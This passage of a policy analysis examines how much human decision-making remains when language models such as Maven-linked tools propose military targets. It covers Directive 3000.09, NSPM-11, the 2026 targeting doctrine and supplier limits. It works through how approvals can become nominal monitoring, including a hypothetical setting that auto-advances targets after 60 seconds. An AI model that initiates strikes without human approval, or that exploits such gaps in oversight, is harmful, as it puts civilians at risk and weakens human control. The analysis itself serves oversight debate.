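The officials near the top mostly control reviews that take place before a model produces any output, and those reviews go on the list of earlier permissions. Commanders control most of what H measures. A commander could cut the human decisions after a model's output from seven to three by delegating engagement authority and moving the riverside warehouse to dynamic targeting. Washington would have no say unless the expected harm to civilians exceeded the regional limit.

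The counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how a secretary can speed up weapon reviews without changing H. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. The rules for using these weapons stay the same. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. ExecutiveGov lists no similar duty for officials who approve one, so refusing a request now takes more work than approving it.

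### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). The current public text is the first major update since the 2012 original, according to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*. Scharre led the group that drafted the original.

The definitions depend on who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If an operator can watch it and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks as such a group, but not "any tank of this model".

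Just Security gives examples of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous because it can find and attack enemy radars by itself. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight after losing radio contact, but they fit the semi-autonomous category because operators had already chosen the target groups on their screens.

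The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and time the shot.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a decision point during an attack, but a weapon can comply without operator input by breaking off.

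Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Four years later, the publication still could not establish whether any had.

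The senior review does not add to H, because it covers a type of weapon and ends long before any particular strike. Four officials give a total of six approvals, but the weapon they approve could still attack with an H of zero.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A weapon of any category must be designed to let the people who use it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. It sets no number of approvals, no minimum time for each and no rule about what evidence a person must see. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

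This is a reasonable argument against setting the same minimum number of approvals for every weapon. Requiring three would make missile defense impossible, and a minimum of zero would protect nobody. But the Pentagon could set different minimums for different targets. For a building that will still be there tomorrow, it could require approval from at least two people who have seen independent evidence of what the building is. This would not affect a crew trying to shoot down a missile.

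Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. It defines a class of weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved. But in June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

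### Does it cover a model that proposes targets?

Suppose again that a language model proposes the riverside warehouse as a target. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system". Maven runs on headquarters computers and carries no munitions, so the Pentagon could easily treat it as office software. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues possible targets to an operator, and a model that nominates targets does much the same job.

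CSIS points out that an autonomous weapon is defined by the human's role in targeting, not by what the system is made of. But in practice, people still apply the definition to a drone or a munition. How a language model is classified probably depends on where its output goes.

| Where the model's proposal goes | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| To an analyst, who may put it on the targeting board | Not a weapon system | No |
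| To an operator, who selects the target and launches a linked weapon | Semi-autonomous | No |
| To a linked weapon, which attacks unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, unless exempt or waived |
| To a linked weapon that nobody can stop | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

These categories are inferences from the definitions. If they are right, the directive does not cover a model that nominates targets for people to consider. Linking the model to a weapon would bring it under the directive, but a senior review would be required only if no person selects the target. A headquarters could therefore cut the number of human decisions from seven to one without needing a senior review.

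Even that one decision may involve little human judgment. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. When a model identifies the warehouse and an operator clicks "accept" three seconds later, it is debatable which of them identified it. The Pentagon would presumably say the operator did. Under the definitions used for H, the approval is nominal because three seconds is too little time to find a good reason to refuse.

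### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, which according to CSIS had no fixed review schedule before.

Trump did not order the Pentagon to remove human approvals. The new directive must respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable for complying with the law on civil liberties. But the directive must also fit a policy of faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system would meet that definition if someone watched it on a screen and could switch it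 off, even if no one approved its actions beforehand.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no public report had confirmed whether Hegseth had issued the update, and the 2023 text was still the latest version that outsiders could read. Vincent's 2 December article about the planned Autonomous Warfare Command mentions no new directive, but that is weak evidence that none was issued. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Trump's memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

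Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. He wanted answers to six questions by 26 June. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations" from AI decision-support software. The 2023 directive probably doesn't cover such recommendations when they only go to an analyst, so a full answer would have shown whether the Pentagon planned to include them.

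Gallego also warned that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Most discussions of human control leave out this risk. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week.

### Who checks

The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late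 2024 until August 2025.

The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. A policy in which people monitor AI instead of approving its actions depends on that monitoring. However, some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all of them.

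### From starting an attack to watching one

The April 2026 targeting doctrine suggests that the Pentagon is considering such a policy. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting envisions a move from current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

The quoted words don't specify which actions they cover. Software initiates an action whether it points a camera at a road or fires a missile. If those actions include attacks, the change could reduce H even though the same person sits at the same screen.

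In the invented example of the truck beside the quarry, the targeting officer on the six-minute shortcut has two minutes to approve the attack before the aircraft starts to line up. Suppose the software instead sends the order immediately, and the officer can cancel it during the two minutes the aircraft needs to line up. T falls to four minutes, while H is still two and the review time is still three minutes, so by these measures the change saves time and has no drawback.

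If the officer is on the phone and doesn't respond, the aircraft stays where it is under the old procedure. The new procedure instead forwards the attack to the crew, which reduces H to one.

The effect grows with the number of attacks. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are on wrong targets. The officers on duty have time to review 600, chosen at random. They catch 90% of the errors they review and never reject a correct target.

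| | Officers must approve each attack | Officers may stop each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on correct targets | 570 | 950 |
| Attacks on wrong targets | 3 | 23 |
| Attacks that no officer reviewed | 0 | 400 |

The officers do the same work in both columns. A shortage of time delays or prevents attacks when the officers must approve them, but lets attacks through when the officers may only intervene. In the second case, the officers add nothing to H for the 400 attacks they never looked at. Whether 380 more hits are worth 20 more mistakes depends on the targets. They probably are if the targets are missiles on their way to a base, but if the targets are warehouses, most of the 380 could have waited until the officers had time.

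The 2023 directive would only partly limit this change. A weapon that launches by itself while an officer watches is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, so an attack on anything other than an incoming threat would normally require the senior review. But if the software only sends orders to a crewed aircraft, the crew still chooses whether to attack, so the officer's approval could disappear without a review.

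The doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for priorities, timing and compliance with the law, and requires the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output "without human oversight". An appendix warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI, but Bloomberg reports that it doesn't provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. The official didn't define "critical". If the department decided that striking a target on an approved list was routine, software could start such strikes and the statement would still be true.

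### What suppliers can refuse

Companies that sell language models can set their own limits. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic's position is that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Every route from Claude's output to a strike would then need an H of at least one. That requirement rules out software that fires by itself, but a single hurried approval would satisfy it. As worded, the reliability objection is temporary, since a more reliable model would remove it.

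OpenAI has said that the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud. A model in a data center can't guide a drone that has lost its radio link, so this term keeps the model off the weapon itself. Unlike Anthropic's term, it sets no minimum for H, because it doesn't require anyone to read what the model writes. A cloud model could still send "attack the vehicle under the bridge with asset 3" to a headquarters program that passes the order on automatically.

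The Pentagon objects to suppliers deciding how it uses what it buys. Trump's memorandum makes this objection policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is legitimate, because a supplier that could switch off a model during a battle might get soldiers killed, and voters can't remove its executives. But the government's rules set no minimum number of approvals, so a supplier's terms may be the clearest written requirement for a human decision.

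The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit government use. The text is narrower because it targets a company's power to interfere with a system, which a contract prohibiting one use doesn't necessarily provide. Companies will probably follow the broader reading anyway after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. An appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

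A supplier's limit also applies only while the customer uses that supplier's model. If Shyam Sankar of Palantir is right that the people who build Maven applications choose their own models, they can avoid one company's terms by choosing another company's model.

### Settings

A software administrator could remove an approval without any change in law, doctrine or contract. Suppose a targeting board moves a target to the next column only after an officer clicks "approve". In one afternoon, an administrator could change the setting so that the target moves after 60 seconds unless the officer objects, which would turn approval into monitoring. No public source shows whether Maven has such a setting or who could change it.

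A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated software change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction, issued by chief information officer Kirsten Davies, also requires developers to record which models they used to write or test software.

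These provisions cover code that AI writes, so they wouldn't stop an administrator from changing the 60-second setting by hand. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when someone changes a weapon system after its first operational tests, but that requirement doesn't apply if Maven isn't a weapon system. The Pentagon could close the gap by classifying every confirmation step in targeting software as safety-critical, whoever changes it, and by logging the changes.

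### Congress

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would put some of this into law. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share the results of safety tests.

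The bill's planning provision would extend the standard to language models that draft courses of action, which the directive probably doesn't cover. A defense secretary also couldn't waive the provision as easily as a department policy. But the bill uses the directive's phrase without explaining what human judgment would involve, so it sets no number either. Jacqueline Viteznik's proposed five-second minimum is more specific about time but doesn't specify the number of people.

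Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that AI policy can be out of date within six months. This is a good reason to keep the names of technologies out of a law, but a requirement that two people examine independent evidence before a strike on a building would not go out of date with a new model. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, is less worried than Gallego about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He still told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

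The same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. When the National Law Review described that provision in October, only the Senate's version contained it. It is unclear whether that provision or those on human judgment will survive in the final bill. Congress has limited control over the command either way. The president can set one up under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the defense secretary can delegate "available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate.

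### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further away. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

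Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority can approve a resolution.

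Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations. The mandate is formal progress, because the experts are now supposed to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. But the countries that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028.

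Even a strict treaty might not affect most uses of language models in targeting, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A model that proposes the warehouse to an analyst would fall outside that description, however little time the analyst spent on the proposal.

### The duty to take precautions

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of war. The same law applies to every strike that starts with a language model's text. Among other things, it requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel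 or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. No fixed number of approvals could meet that standard in every case. Seven officers who read the same old database record may do less to verify a target than one analyst who looks at a recent satellite image. The UN mission that investigated Minab applied the feasibility standard to the US strike.

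Better software can make the duty more demanding. In 2003, comparing every target with a current public map would have taken a large staff. If a program can now do it in a second, the check is feasible for almost any planned strike, and a commander who skips it needs a reason. The same applies to rereading the original reports if a language model can find the relevant passages quickly.

It is more defensible to read the duty to check targets as applying to the pace of planned strikes too, so a commander who can't verify 340 targets in a day should strike fewer. Commanders may reply that they have hundreds of targets and no time to check each one, but if a self-imposed schedule could make a check infeasible, an army could reduce its legal duties by bombing faster.
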